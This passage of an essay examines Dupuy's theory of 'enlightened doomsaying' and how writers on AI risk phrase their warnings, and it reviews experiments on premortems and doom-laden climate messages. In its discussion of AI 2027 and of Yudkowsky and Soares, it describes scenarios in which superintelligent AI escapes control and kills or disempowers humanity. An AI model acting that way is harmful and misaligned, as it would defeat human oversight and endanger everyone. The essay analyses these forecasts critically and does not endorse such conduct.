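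In 2005 he answered by adding the words "barring an accident". People block the catastrophe, but a slight chance remains that they will fail. He calls this chance ε (epsilon), a letter mathematicians use for very small quantities, and writes that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because it has a probability ε of not working.

This sounds like explaining that a drug works 999 times in 1,000 because it fails once. Dupuy admits that the claim would be a tautology in branching time, but argues that it isn't one in projected time, because it stops being true when ε is zero. If the catastrophe has no place in the future, nothing deters people and they stop taking care. So the fixed future has to include both the catastrophe, as an accident, and its non-occurrence. He calls this a "superposition", a term from quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in a combination of two states at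 once.

By 2020 Dupuy still described the future as a superposition but no longer used probabilities. He argued that probabilities apply to alternatives, where the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. A necessary future has no alternatives, so it must contain both the catastrophe and its absence, joined by "and" rather than "or". He calls such a future indeterminate, meaning that the future itself is not fully settled, not merely that people lack information about it. The catastrophe has a "weight" in this future, which should be as small as possible, and infinitesimal for something like a world nuclear war. One of his class slides quotes the critic Leo Wieseltier's observation that nuclear deterrence is a total failure if it succeeds only 99.9 per cent of the time. In his 2023 book, Dupuy uses the phrase "degree of its future necessity" to avoid the word "probability".

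### Necessary but not certain

Dupuy distinguishes between calling a catastrophe "certain", which describes what somebody knows, and calling it "necessary", which describes the event itself. He is often read as recommending that people regard the catastrophe as certain, but in a note to his 2020 essay he calls it absurd to say that doing so gives the best chance of avoiding it. He complains that some French "collapsologists", writers who foresee the collapse of industrial civilisation, have credited him with this slogan.

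Dupuy criticizes writers such as Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, who wrote in 2019 that the collapse of global society was certain around 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy says that such writers stop there, "frozen in their powerlessness", and never consider that their own words might help people escape. According to Declerck and Macraigne in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, he also accuses the collapsologists Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens of closing off the future. This is a little unfair, because according to Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, Servigne and Stevens called collapse certain but added that saying so made it possible to avoid catastrophic consequences.

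Karl Jaspers warned against being certain of either war or peace. He wrote that only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can behave rationally and do everything possible to ward it off, and this is the attitude Dupuy wants. Dupuy applies the warning to both the collapsologists and the optimists who assume that humanity always muddles through, because both make the catastrophe more likely by persuading people that they need not act. If it happens, both will have helped cause it, even though only the collapsologists will have predicted it.

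Readers understandably attributed the slogan to Dupuy. The subtitle of his 2002 book means "when the impossible is certain". In his 2023 book, he tells readers to assume that the worst is going to occur and, for that reason, to do everything they can to prevent it. The distinction between certainty and necessity is clear enough on paper, but an ordinary listener told that a catastrophe is bound to happen will probably conclude that it is certain.

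Even Dupuy's own example is awkward for his proposal. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Dupuy comments that Snow should have written "mathematical necessity". The arsenals grew and the war did not happen, so Snow's prediction was wrong with either word.

### Near misses and minority reports

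Dupuy offers two models of a future that contains both a catastrophe and its avoidance. One is the near miss, a catastrophe that almost happened and left evidence of how close it came. He says that the world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times during and after the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed survival to luck rather than deterrence, saying "We lucked out." Dupuy thinks this conclusion may be too hasty, because the repeated scares may have protected people by keeping them from growing used to the danger. On this view, the superpowers survived because they stayed close enough to nuclear war to remain alert to it, but not so close that it broke out.

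Dupuy explains the feeling with a story about his daughter, who flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same daily flight disappeared at sea. Years later he was still shaken, and he asks whether he would have felt the same fear if she had flown a week, a month or a year before the crash. Planes land safely every day without frightening anyone, but in a near miss people see the catastrophe even though they escaped it.

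Near misses also help with a problem peculiar to nuclear weapons. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that criminal law deters people partly because it sometimes fails to. Some people break the law, and everyone else sees them punished. Nuclear deterrence can't work this way, because even one failure would be a catastrophe. A near miss can create some of the fear that a nuclear war would.

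The near miss has a serious flaw as a model of projected time, though. Dupuy is frightened by his daughter's flight because she could have been on the plane that crashed, just as people are frightened by the Cuban missile crisis because it could have ended in war. In projected time, an event that never happens was impossible, so neither thought makes sense. Dupuy's best illustration is therefore frightening only in the branching time he wants people to give up.

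The other model comes from "The Minority Report", a 1956 story by Philip K. Dick. Three seers foresee murders, and the police arrest the would-be murderers before they can kill. In the later film, one character objects that it isn't the future if you stop it. Dupuy is more interested in the title, which refers to a dissenting vision. When the seers disagree, the majority's vision becomes the official one and the third seer's is recorded as a dissent. Dupuy compares this to the way the United States Supreme Court publishes dissenting opinions alongside its decisions.

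According to Dupuy, a prophecy of doom should announce that people will escape, with the catastrophe visible only faintly, like a watermark. He puns on the verb "contain" to say that the good future both includes the catastrophe and holds it back.

This differs greatly from Noah's warning, which announced only the flood. It also partly answers Shores, who asks why people who believed in projected time could not simply fix a future without a catastrophe and then carry out the actions that lead to it. By 2020 Dupuy was proposing something close to this, but he kept the watermark because he agreed with Jaspers that people who feel sure of peace become careless.

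### Whether the superposition is only a small probability

Ordinary probabilities can reproduce most of what Dupuy describes. Suppose everyone relaxes if experts announce no risk of catastrophe, and the real risk is then 40 per cent. If experts announce a risk of one in a thousand or more, people stay on guard and the real risk is one in a thousand. An announcement of one in a thousand therefore stays correct after people react, but an announcement of zero does not. Dupuy thought this break at ε = 0 showed the need for something beyond ordinary uncertainty, but here it occurs in branching time.

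The comparison with quantum mechanics doesn't justify the distinction. Physicists calculate precise probabilities from superpositions, so a superposition is no reason to refuse to assign probabilities. They can also show by experiment that a particle in a superposition behaves differently from one in a single unknown state. Dupuy's essays describe no comparable test for the future, and in 2020 he declined to pursue the analogy because it would raise too many problems.

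Without probabilities, it is also unclear what a "weight" measures. Dupuy says the weight of a major catastrophe should be as small as possible. If reducing the weight does not make the catastrophe less likely, he needs to explain why anyone should reduce it. A government that can afford to address only one of two dangers would also want to know which has the greater weight, and he gives no way to find out.

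A different argument reaches a similar conclusion without a new conception of time. *The probability of nuclear war, the philosophy of time* (2009) recounts the economist Kenneth Boulding's 1972 point that anyone who admits nuclear war has any chance of happening, however small, seems to accept that it will happen eventually. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war is about 37 per cent over a century and less than 1 per cent over five centuries. Dupuy's 2023 claim that a monumental catastrophe is bound to occur once it is possible sounds much like this argument.

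Boulding's conclusion holds only if the yearly risk doesn't fall towards zero. If people halved it every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk over all future time would stay below 2 per cent. This gives them a good reason to keep reducing the risk. Dupuy's own account of luck is weaker. He writes that luck will one day tire of the coin coming up heads, and that tails should have come up long ago, but a fair coin is no more likely to land tails after a long run of heads.

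Dupuy's advice about how to think about risk remains distinctive. People who hear that a risk is tiny tend to round it down to zero, or multiply it by the damage and compare the result with other costs. Dupuy wants them to keep the whole catastrophe in mind, however small its weight. He borrows an image from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote of nuclear deterrence that you don't tangle with tigers. Someone who meets a tiger keeps away without first working out the odds of an attack.

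According to Chou's notes, a listener at Stanford suggested to Dupuy that projected time was a psychological device and not a metaphysical one. Dupuy answered that on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, everyone was saying that the worst had now become possible, as though it had not been possible before. He added that opinion polls and other institutions already build this kind of time into public life. His examples suggest that people often talk and act as if the future were fixed, but they don't show that it is, and a theory that aims to be useful and not true hardly needs them to. If usefulness is the test, though, the theory depends on whether people who think this way avoid more catastrophes, and metaphysics cannot settle that.

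### Objections to the fixed future

Shores tries to work out exactly what a doomsayer in projected time is claiming. In the simplest version, the catastrophe is bound to happen but has no date, and every precaution delays it. Dupuy can't accept this as it stands, because he thinks fixing a catastrophe and then avoiding it is both contradictory and discouraging. On Shores's reading, Dupuy therefore fixes a moment after the catastrophe. For example, Noah says today that the flood will have happened by next week. If the city is dry next week, his statement becomes false from then on, although it was true when he made it. Dupuy allows this because he thinks the truth of a claim about what is possible or necessary can depend on when someone makes it.

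This makes the theory consistent, but it also makes a warning hard to defend afterwards, because "It was true when I said it" sounds like the excuse of a false prophet. Shores asks what happens after a predicted catastrophe fails to arrive. People might announce a new one each time, but then they would build up a record of predicted futures that differ from the actual one, which looks very much like branching time.

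Dupuy has also been inconsistent about how long people can postpone the catastrophe. In a 2014 book quoted by Shores, Dupuy wrote that fate may forget about us for a very long time, "but not forever". In 2023 he wrote that it may be within our power to postpone the catastrophe for all eternity. But a catastrophe postponed forever never happens, and in projected time an event that never happens is impossible.

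Critics have also asked whether the method could work in politics. A group can adopt a fixed future only if its members agree on one, and Shores doubts that companies and governments that profit from fossil fuels would agree to a future that requires them to stop. French planners offered prosperity, so most parties had a reason to join in, whereas a plan to avert a catastrophe usually requires some of the most powerful parties to give something up.

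Shores supports his doubt with a story from the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men invited to talk about the future of technology. The men spent an hour asking how to keep control of their armed guards after society collapsed. The story counts against Dupuy's diagnosis as well as his remedy, because the men already believed in the catastrophe and that belief led them to plan their own escape. Shores suggests that people who face such opponents need to think of the future as still undecided, so they have something to fight for.

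The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas raised similar worries in *De l'incrédulité à l'action* (2008). According to Shores, Pelopidas thought people might find the method so hard to put into practice that they would sit back and hope for luck. He also thought people might need to live through a terrible catastrophe, which is what they are trying to avoid, before they could fear the next one enough. Near misses may partly address this second worry, at least for dangers that produce them. Dupuy concedes many of the practical difficulties and has written that enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action.

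Dupuy (2010) rejects the charge of fatalism. In *Penser les événements extrêmes*, he denies that his view implies that everything is already written, though he admits that it takes a lot of theoretical work to convince oneself of this. People's actions still cause the future in projected time, so they have a reason to act, but it is less clear whether they would feel that reason. Gillouard quotes two critics of collapsology, Benedikte Zitouni and François Thoreau, who argue that talk of catastrophe makes sense only if people can ward it off, and otherwise leads to cynicism. Gillouard's counterexample is the French philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted the collapse of modern society in 1934 and went on campaigning against oppression until she died.

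Projected time also has a moral consequence that many people will find hard to accept. If whatever is possible happens, there is no difference between threatening to destroy a country and destroying it. In his 2021 article, Dupuy concludes that a state with the means to kill a billion people has in a sense already killed them, and that merely possessing nuclear weapons is therefore an abomination. But he recommends this conception of time because it is useful, not because it is true. That makes it a weak basis for finding anyone guilty of a billion deaths, though there are other grounds for condemning nuclear weapons.

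Jonas had a simpler rule. As Gillouard explains, he held that when humanity's survival may be at stake, people should treat a doubtful but possible catastrophe as certain when deciding what to do. They need not believe that it is certain, necessary or already part of the future. Jonas insisted that a catastrophe remains avoidable until it happens, and he thought it irresponsible to declare it inevitable too early. Dupuy would object that people who merely act as if a catastrophe were coming do not really believe in it, and will stop acting when doing so demands more of them.

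## How AI risk writers word their warnings

Dupuy doubts that conditional warnings move people, because people don't believe in a catastrophe that is merely possible. In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert raised a similar doubt about warnings of human extinction, but his argument doesn't require a new theory of time. If someone warns that disaster will come unless people act, listeners can agree and still relax, because they know that people will act. A prediction that disaster is likely all things considered doesn't give them that reason to relax. Schubert suggested that this might be why people so often predict disasters instead of giving conditional warnings. One could argue that people make such predictions because they are self-defeating.

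Schubert's main claim was that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, a tendency he called sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution. Schubert thought many predictions of environmental disaster, exhausted resources and Y2K failures had gone wrong in the same way. He thought forecasters make this mistake partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it, and partly because they slide between forecasting what will happen and warning what will happen if people don't act. The resulting mixture is too pessimistic if read as a pure prediction.

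His examples are weak evidence, because he drew them from predictions that had failed. Readers responded with examples of disasters that people saw coming and did not stop, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. One noted that a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to gather. For extinction, the sample is bound to be biased, because nobody would be left to record a case in which humanity had failed to prevent it.

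Schubert claimed only that the bias was one reason to worry somewhat less, and he accepted that other reasons might outweigh it. He thought people were more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if they could not see it in time, or could not act once they did. Both could be true of AI, because the danger might become obvious only late, and rival companies and governments might be unable to stop together. He also warned against using his argument to justify fewer precautions, since optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too.

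His objection to conditional warnings is strongest when the condition is that nobody does anything. But a forecaster can choose a more realistic condition, such as governments doing only what they have promised so far. That condition is harder to dismiss, because listeners have often seen governments do no more than they promised.

### Forecasts that state the response

Unfolding Atlas, drawing on Schubert, recommends the same remedy as Boeken and colleagues, a separate forecast for each possible response. The essay uses climate science to show what happens without separate forecasts. Climate scientists often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. According to Unfolding Atlas, their most dire predictions probably won't come true, largely because those predictions have already prompted investment and regulation. The essay adds that scientists worry that allowing for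 this response would calm the fears that drive it. This is plausible, but the essay offers no interviews or surveys to support it, and journalists' preference for alarming quotations could also explain why scientists sound more alarming in the media.

A reader of the essay agreed that people make too few conditional forecasts but denied there was a paradox, arguing that there is usually an unconditional forecast that stays true after it is published. The 1954 theorem supports this objection, so the argument for conditional forecasts has to be that such an unconditional forecast is hard to find and would be of little help to a government still deciding what to do.

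The same reader thought that many forecasts that sound unconditional are about the "default trajectory", meaning what will happen if things carry on as they are. This reading is charitable, but it leaves the default undefined. One forecaster may assume that governments will pass no more AI laws, while another may assume that they will keep passing them at the present rate.

### How people who agree can give different probabilities

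People who work on AI risk often ask one another for a "p(doom)", a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Their answers differ widely, even among people who have thought about the subject for years. Unfolding Atlas suggests that part of the disagreement may come from unstated assumptions about how companies and governments will respond.

Suppose Anna and Ben agree on how dangerous AI would be under each of three responses, and disagree only about which response is likely.

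| Response | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Anna's probability of this response | Ben's probability of this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race with little regulation | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Governments pass strict national safety laws | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| Governments agree on an international halt | 4% | 5% | 50% |

Each of them calculates an overall risk by multiplying the risk under each response by the probability of that response, then adding up the results. Anna gets 43 per cent and Ben gets 15. They agree completely about AI but disagree about politics, so technical research on AI will not bring their numbers together. A journalist would probably still describe Anna as a pessimist about AI and Ben as an optimist. Both would also have the same reason to support a halt.

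Agreement on p(doom) can be just as misleading. Carla and Ben both put it at 15 per cent. Carla thinks the risk is the same whatever anyone does, so she regards a halt as a waste of effort. Ben thinks the risk would be 50 per cent with a race and 4 per cent with a halt.

### Toby Ord's one in six

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of this kind in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in six from all causes. Ord counts a permanent collapse of human prospects as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction. In *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (University of Oxford, 2020), he compares humanity's position to a game of Russian roulette, in which one of the gun's six chambers holds a bullet.

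Ord's one-in-six estimate assumed that people would come to take these risks seriously and make substantial efforts to reduce them. He thought the total risk would be about twice as high under business as usual. In terms of Russian roulette, humanity was heading for a gun with two bullets. Ord expected it to remove one in time, and with more effort it might remove the other.

Ord's estimate is an unconditional forecast, so it already allows for people's response to the risk, which Schubert thought forecasters tended to forget. His figure comparable to another writer's business-as-usual estimate is one in three. That figure covers all the risks together, so it doesn't show how much of his one in ten for AI depends on people's efforts.

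A minister who hears "one in six" might think it tolerable and decide that no further effort is necessary, although Ord had already counted on further effort to get the figure that low. Unfolding Atlas gives an example from football. Forecasters usually expected Liverpool to win, but the striker Mohamed Salah did not conclude that he could stop scoring, since the forecasters assumed that he would try. Unlike Salah, a government that hears only the number does not know that the forecast counts on its effort.

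### Yudkowsky's two wordings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published a post on 1 April 2022 announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was a joke, but he was serious about the prognosis. In a discussion published the previous November, he had already called the situation "incredibly grim".

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's post, summarises his argument. He holds that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is extremely hard, and nobody has a plausible plan or is on track to find one. He concludes that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival, and that thinking of this as dying with dignity will help them do it. Yudkowsky also wrote that humanity was not going to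 try very hard. He had considered how people would respond and expected the response to be feeble, whereas a forecaster with sleepwalk bias might forget the response altogether. His forecast was therefore close to unconditional.

Measuring progress in log odds can give people a reason to keep working even when doom looks nearly certain, because they can still see improvement. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of doom, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the chance of survival from 1 per cent to about 2 doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 33 per cent to 50. Both are equal progress in log odds, although the second improvement is about seventeen times as large in percentage points.

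Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the two measures rank plans in the same order. Yudkowsky's proposal is thus a motivational device, much as the Stanford listener thought projected time was. The reply to his post objected to the proposal's effect on motivation. Even if doom was very likely and maximising the log odds was the right aim, the reply's author found the idea of dying with dignity "demotivating and depressing", but accepted that other people might react differently.

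Two years later MIRI (2024) announced a change of strategy in its newsletter. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop developing the most advanced AI for a very long time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is a conditional warning.

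The full claim, which Lawfare quotes, adds conditions to the title: everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence using techniques remotely like current ones and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The claim would be false only if someone built it that way and people survived. A lasting international ban would not refute it, but would make the 2022 prognosis look badly wrong.

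Between 2022 and 2025, Yudkowsky could have kept the same view of what superintelligence would do and become slightly more hopeful about what governments would do, moving a little way from Anna's position towards Ben's. When the book came out, he told ABC News that he was trying everything he could to prevent extinction, according to Good Morning America's *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025).

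### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines a forecast with a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research and builds systems far more capable than people. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. It votes to continue in the "race" ending, where AI eventually kills everyone, and to slow down in the "slowdown" ending, where humanity flourishes.

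"AI 2027" says that it aims for predictive accuracy and does not recommend anything. A footnote adds that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. It denies doing this and expresses hope that the events described will not happen. This is the reverse of what Pierre Massé's planners did when they published a future because they wanted it to happen.

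The authors did not give the two endings equal standing, although the endings look like conditional forecasts, one for each result of the vote. They wrote the race ending first, without aiming at any particular outcome. They then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way things could end, and described it as their best guess about how people could successfully muddle through. The slowdown ending is therefore a guess at how people would survive, assuming they do. A government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how likely survival is if it slows down.

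*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on MIRI's website, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending depends on wildly optimistic miracles. This disagreement is about what would happen after a given decision, so unlike Anna and Ben's, it would remain even if everyone agreed about politics.

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, objected to the whole approach in Reboot's interview *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She thought the authors' emphasis on accuracy and on their forecasting credentials made the near future seem inevitable, especially to people new to the subject. Their hope that it would not happen was in a footnote, and they said little about where readers could intervene. She also found it bleak that humanity's fate should depend on whether a committee split six to four or four to six.

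Huang reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, replied that the team did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said they would publish policy recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. Huang would have preferred the forecast and the recommendations to come out together. She also thought he underrated his influence, and she had a point, since the American vice-president, JD Vance, said within weeks that he had read the scenario.

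The team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published its recommendations fifteen months later, in July 2026, as *AI 2040*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the delay as a way to give the world time to prepare for a technology that people cannot put off for ever.

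The year in the first scenario's title also caused problems. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten at the launch, co-author Scott Alexander explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. But Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event as likely as not to have happened, had already moved to 2028, and other team members' medians were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Many readers remembered only "2027". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected several news articles, including one in *The Guardian*, that had misreported how the team's forecasts had changed.

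The team's dates have since moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, the team estimated progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

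In that August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had never been clear whether they were forecasting when AI would actually reach each milestone, or when it would do so if only technical difficulty held it back. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for other kinds of slowdown, such as government intervention. In practice they had hardly thought about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they decided that all their forecasts from then on would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

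So even co-authors who had forecast together for more than a year had been attaching different conditions to their numbers. They were forecasting the arrival of powerful AI, not the probability of catastrophe, but this is the confusion that Unfolding Atlas suspected. Strangers comparing their p(doom) have probably had it too.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speed-up had come five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. They all now expected a "superhuman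 AI researcher", an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also called for such a slowdown, urging companies to pause or at least pace development while governments worked towards an international agreement.

Their forecast is conditional, like a Bison Futé traffic announcement. If companies pause and no such AI arrives in 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong. But it doesn't give the probability of a pause, so a university or pension fund planning for what will actually happen in 2027 would have to estimate that itself.

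### How the "if" disappears

Few readers see the condition where the author put it. When Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, BroBible changed their "if" to "once" in the headline *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed*. The Yeshiva World wrote in the headline of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence "will end humanity". Both articles quoted the conditional sentence further down. Older warnings have lost their conditions in the same way. People still mock Thomas Malthus for predicting that the world would run out of food, although he said this would happen if population grew without limit, which he did not think was inevitable.

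The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a subtler version of the problem in a 2007 critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. In his account, a writer starts a sentence with a technology that might one day exist and ends it with consequences that demand attention now. Readers stop noticing the "if", even though no journalist has deleted it, and worry about the consequences as though the technology were on its way. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

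Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied his objection to AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that almost none discussed what an uncontrollable AI would need in order to exist, such as chips, investment and political support. They also argued that probabilities make guesses look objective, and that claiming a measure would reduce the risk by a certain percentage amounts to an instruction to adopt that measure.

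Nordmann, like Bareis and colleagues, is mainly worried about the "if" in "if anyone builds superintelligence", while Schubert and Unfolding Atlas are mainly concerned with the "if" in "if nobody acts". The single "if" in Yudkowsky and Soares's title expresses both conditions, because the response they want is for nobody to build superintelligence. A campaigner against building it can accept the title's claim, and so can a sceptic who thinks superintelligence can't be built, though the sceptic would regard the claim as idle speculation.

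Defenders of conditional wording can reply that the first "if" has become much less speculative. Nordmann was writing about technologies that were distant at best, whereas several of the world's richest companies are now openly trying to build superintelligence. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, two years before the acceleration that METR estimated. Their complaint that chips and politics are missing also does not fit AI 2027, which gives figures for computing power and follows the rivalry between the United States and China in detail, but which was outside their sample because they reviewed only peer-reviewed papers. The "then", that superintelligence would kill everyone, still needs evidence of its own, and a reader who has overlooked the "if" may not notice when an author offers evidence only for the "if".

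The headlines are also less distorted than they appear. According to BroBible, Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence could arrive in two or five years and that they would be surprised if it were more than twenty years away. A reader who combines this with their book's title will conclude that everyone is probably going to die soon. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that it isn't too late to change course, and they call for an immediate halt, so their dates must assume that no halt happens. Journalists who leave that out present a call for action as a prediction, though most of their material comes from Yudkowsky and Soares.

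Even if conditions tend to get lost, authors have little reason to leave them out just to choose their own words, because an unconditional forecast has from the start the fault that a conditional one acquires only when people misquote it. An author whose "if" is in print can point to it later. Authors can also make the condition harder to lose. Anyone who repeats the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the condition. Lifland and colleagues, however, put theirs in brackets, and in the full title of their November update, they say the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All".

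The complaint about false precision is harder to answer. Someone who gives a separate risk for each of three responses is guessing three numbers, where p(doom) requires only one, and readers can mistake guesses in a table for measurements. Critics can at least challenge each number separately. Ben could ask Anna why she gives an international halt only a 5 per cent chance, which he couldn't have done if she had told him only "43 per cent".

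Authors can get much the same benefit from an unconditional claim if they set out the argument for it. Bareis and colleagues cite the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues unconditionally that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. But one of his premises is that people will build AI capable of this if they can, because of the incentives they face and their failure to coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this step open, as the condition in their title. A reader who expects governments to stop the technology in time can see which of Dung's premises they disagree with.

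## Whether predictions of catastrophe lead to action, resignation or the catastrophe itself

Dupuy expects people who treat a catastrophe as part of a fixed future to believe in it and act to prevent it. Psychologists have tested several parts of this claim, mostly without Dupuy in mind. They have asked people to imagine that a failure has already happened, or given them gloomy texts to read, and then measured what they believed and whether they acted.

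### Imagining that the failure has already happened

The premortem, a management exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, resembles Noah's mourning for tomorrow's dead. Before a project starts, a leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, and the leader uses the lists to improve the plan. Participants don't have to believe that the future is fixed, and they don't mind trying to prevent a failure they have just described as past.

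Klein's evidence was a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who separated the effect of looking back on an event from the effect of treating it as certain. Noah does both with the flood. Mitchell and her colleagues found that certainty made the difference. According to Collins's *The premortem*, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who treated it as only possible. Klein reported this as a 30 per cent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

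The experiment is awkward for Dupuy because it gives some support to treating a catastrophe as certain, a method he disowns, and none to Noah's future perfect tense. It also measured only how many explanations people produced, and someone can list ten ways a city might flood without doing anything to prepare for a flood.

Later experiments suggest that the explanations are often useful. Collins describes one in which 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing either its drawbacks or its pros and cons did. In another experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams that did a premortem identified more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed.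 They were also better at spotting the unlikely dangers that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise.

Whether people then act is less clear. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did no more than the others to improve their results. This looks like a mild case of what Pelopidas worried about, that Dupuy's readers would do nothing and hope for luck. The stakes were low, though, and blaming bad luck may be accurate for some of these tasks, such as fantasy football.

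### Gloomy messages about the climate

The largest test of doom-laden text is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise presented a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate message on social media. They also offered participants up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and paid a charity to plant a tree for each page completed.

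The doom message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other exercise, and it did so even among sceptics. But people who received it planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people with weak or moderate belief in climate change. None of the eleven exercises increased tree planting in the main analysis, and the largest gains in belief and policy support were only 2.3 and 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

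Part of the drop in tree planting may come from the study's design. The planting task came last, and the exercises that reduced planting were also the longest, so participants may have run out of time. When the researchers adjusted for this, five exercises increased planting, but the doom message was not one of them, and some of the reductions remained. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who have just read about an overwhelming problem may think planting a tree is futile.

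The message described dreadful consequences but did not present them as inevitable, so it tested the effect of Dupuy's gloom but not his idea of a fixed future. The result counts against the idea that a more frightening catastrophe produces more effort. It also shows why people who issue warnings might believe otherwise, since a message's success is easiest to see when people share it. Other kinds of message can do better. A separate tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, identified some that got people to act, although telling people their carbon footprint did not.

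Two experiments came closer to Dupuy's idea of treating the future as real. One of the eleven exercises asked participants to write a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing now to protect the climate. This exercise raised support for climate policies the most, and it worked on all but the firmest sceptics, but it too seemed to reduce tree planting. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) sent American parents letters that AI had written as if from the future. The parents felt more empathy but did not consistently change their behaviour. They also felt no more certain about the danger and no more personally connected to it, although Dupuy's method is supposed to produce both effects.

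Making a distant disaster personal can also narrow people's attention. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that uses AI to write personalised stories about the consequences of policy decisions. The stories made the consequences concrete but sometimes left the politics vague. In a study about science funding, 13 per cent of the responses that described a failure of the tool came from people who had focused on their own predicament instead of the policy. The wealthy men who asked Rushkoff how to control their armed guards were likewise preoccupied with their own safety.

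### What warnings about AI do to opinion

Arguments that AI is dangerous usually change people's minds only a little. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, saw an argument, and then estimated again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest didn't change theirs. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent.

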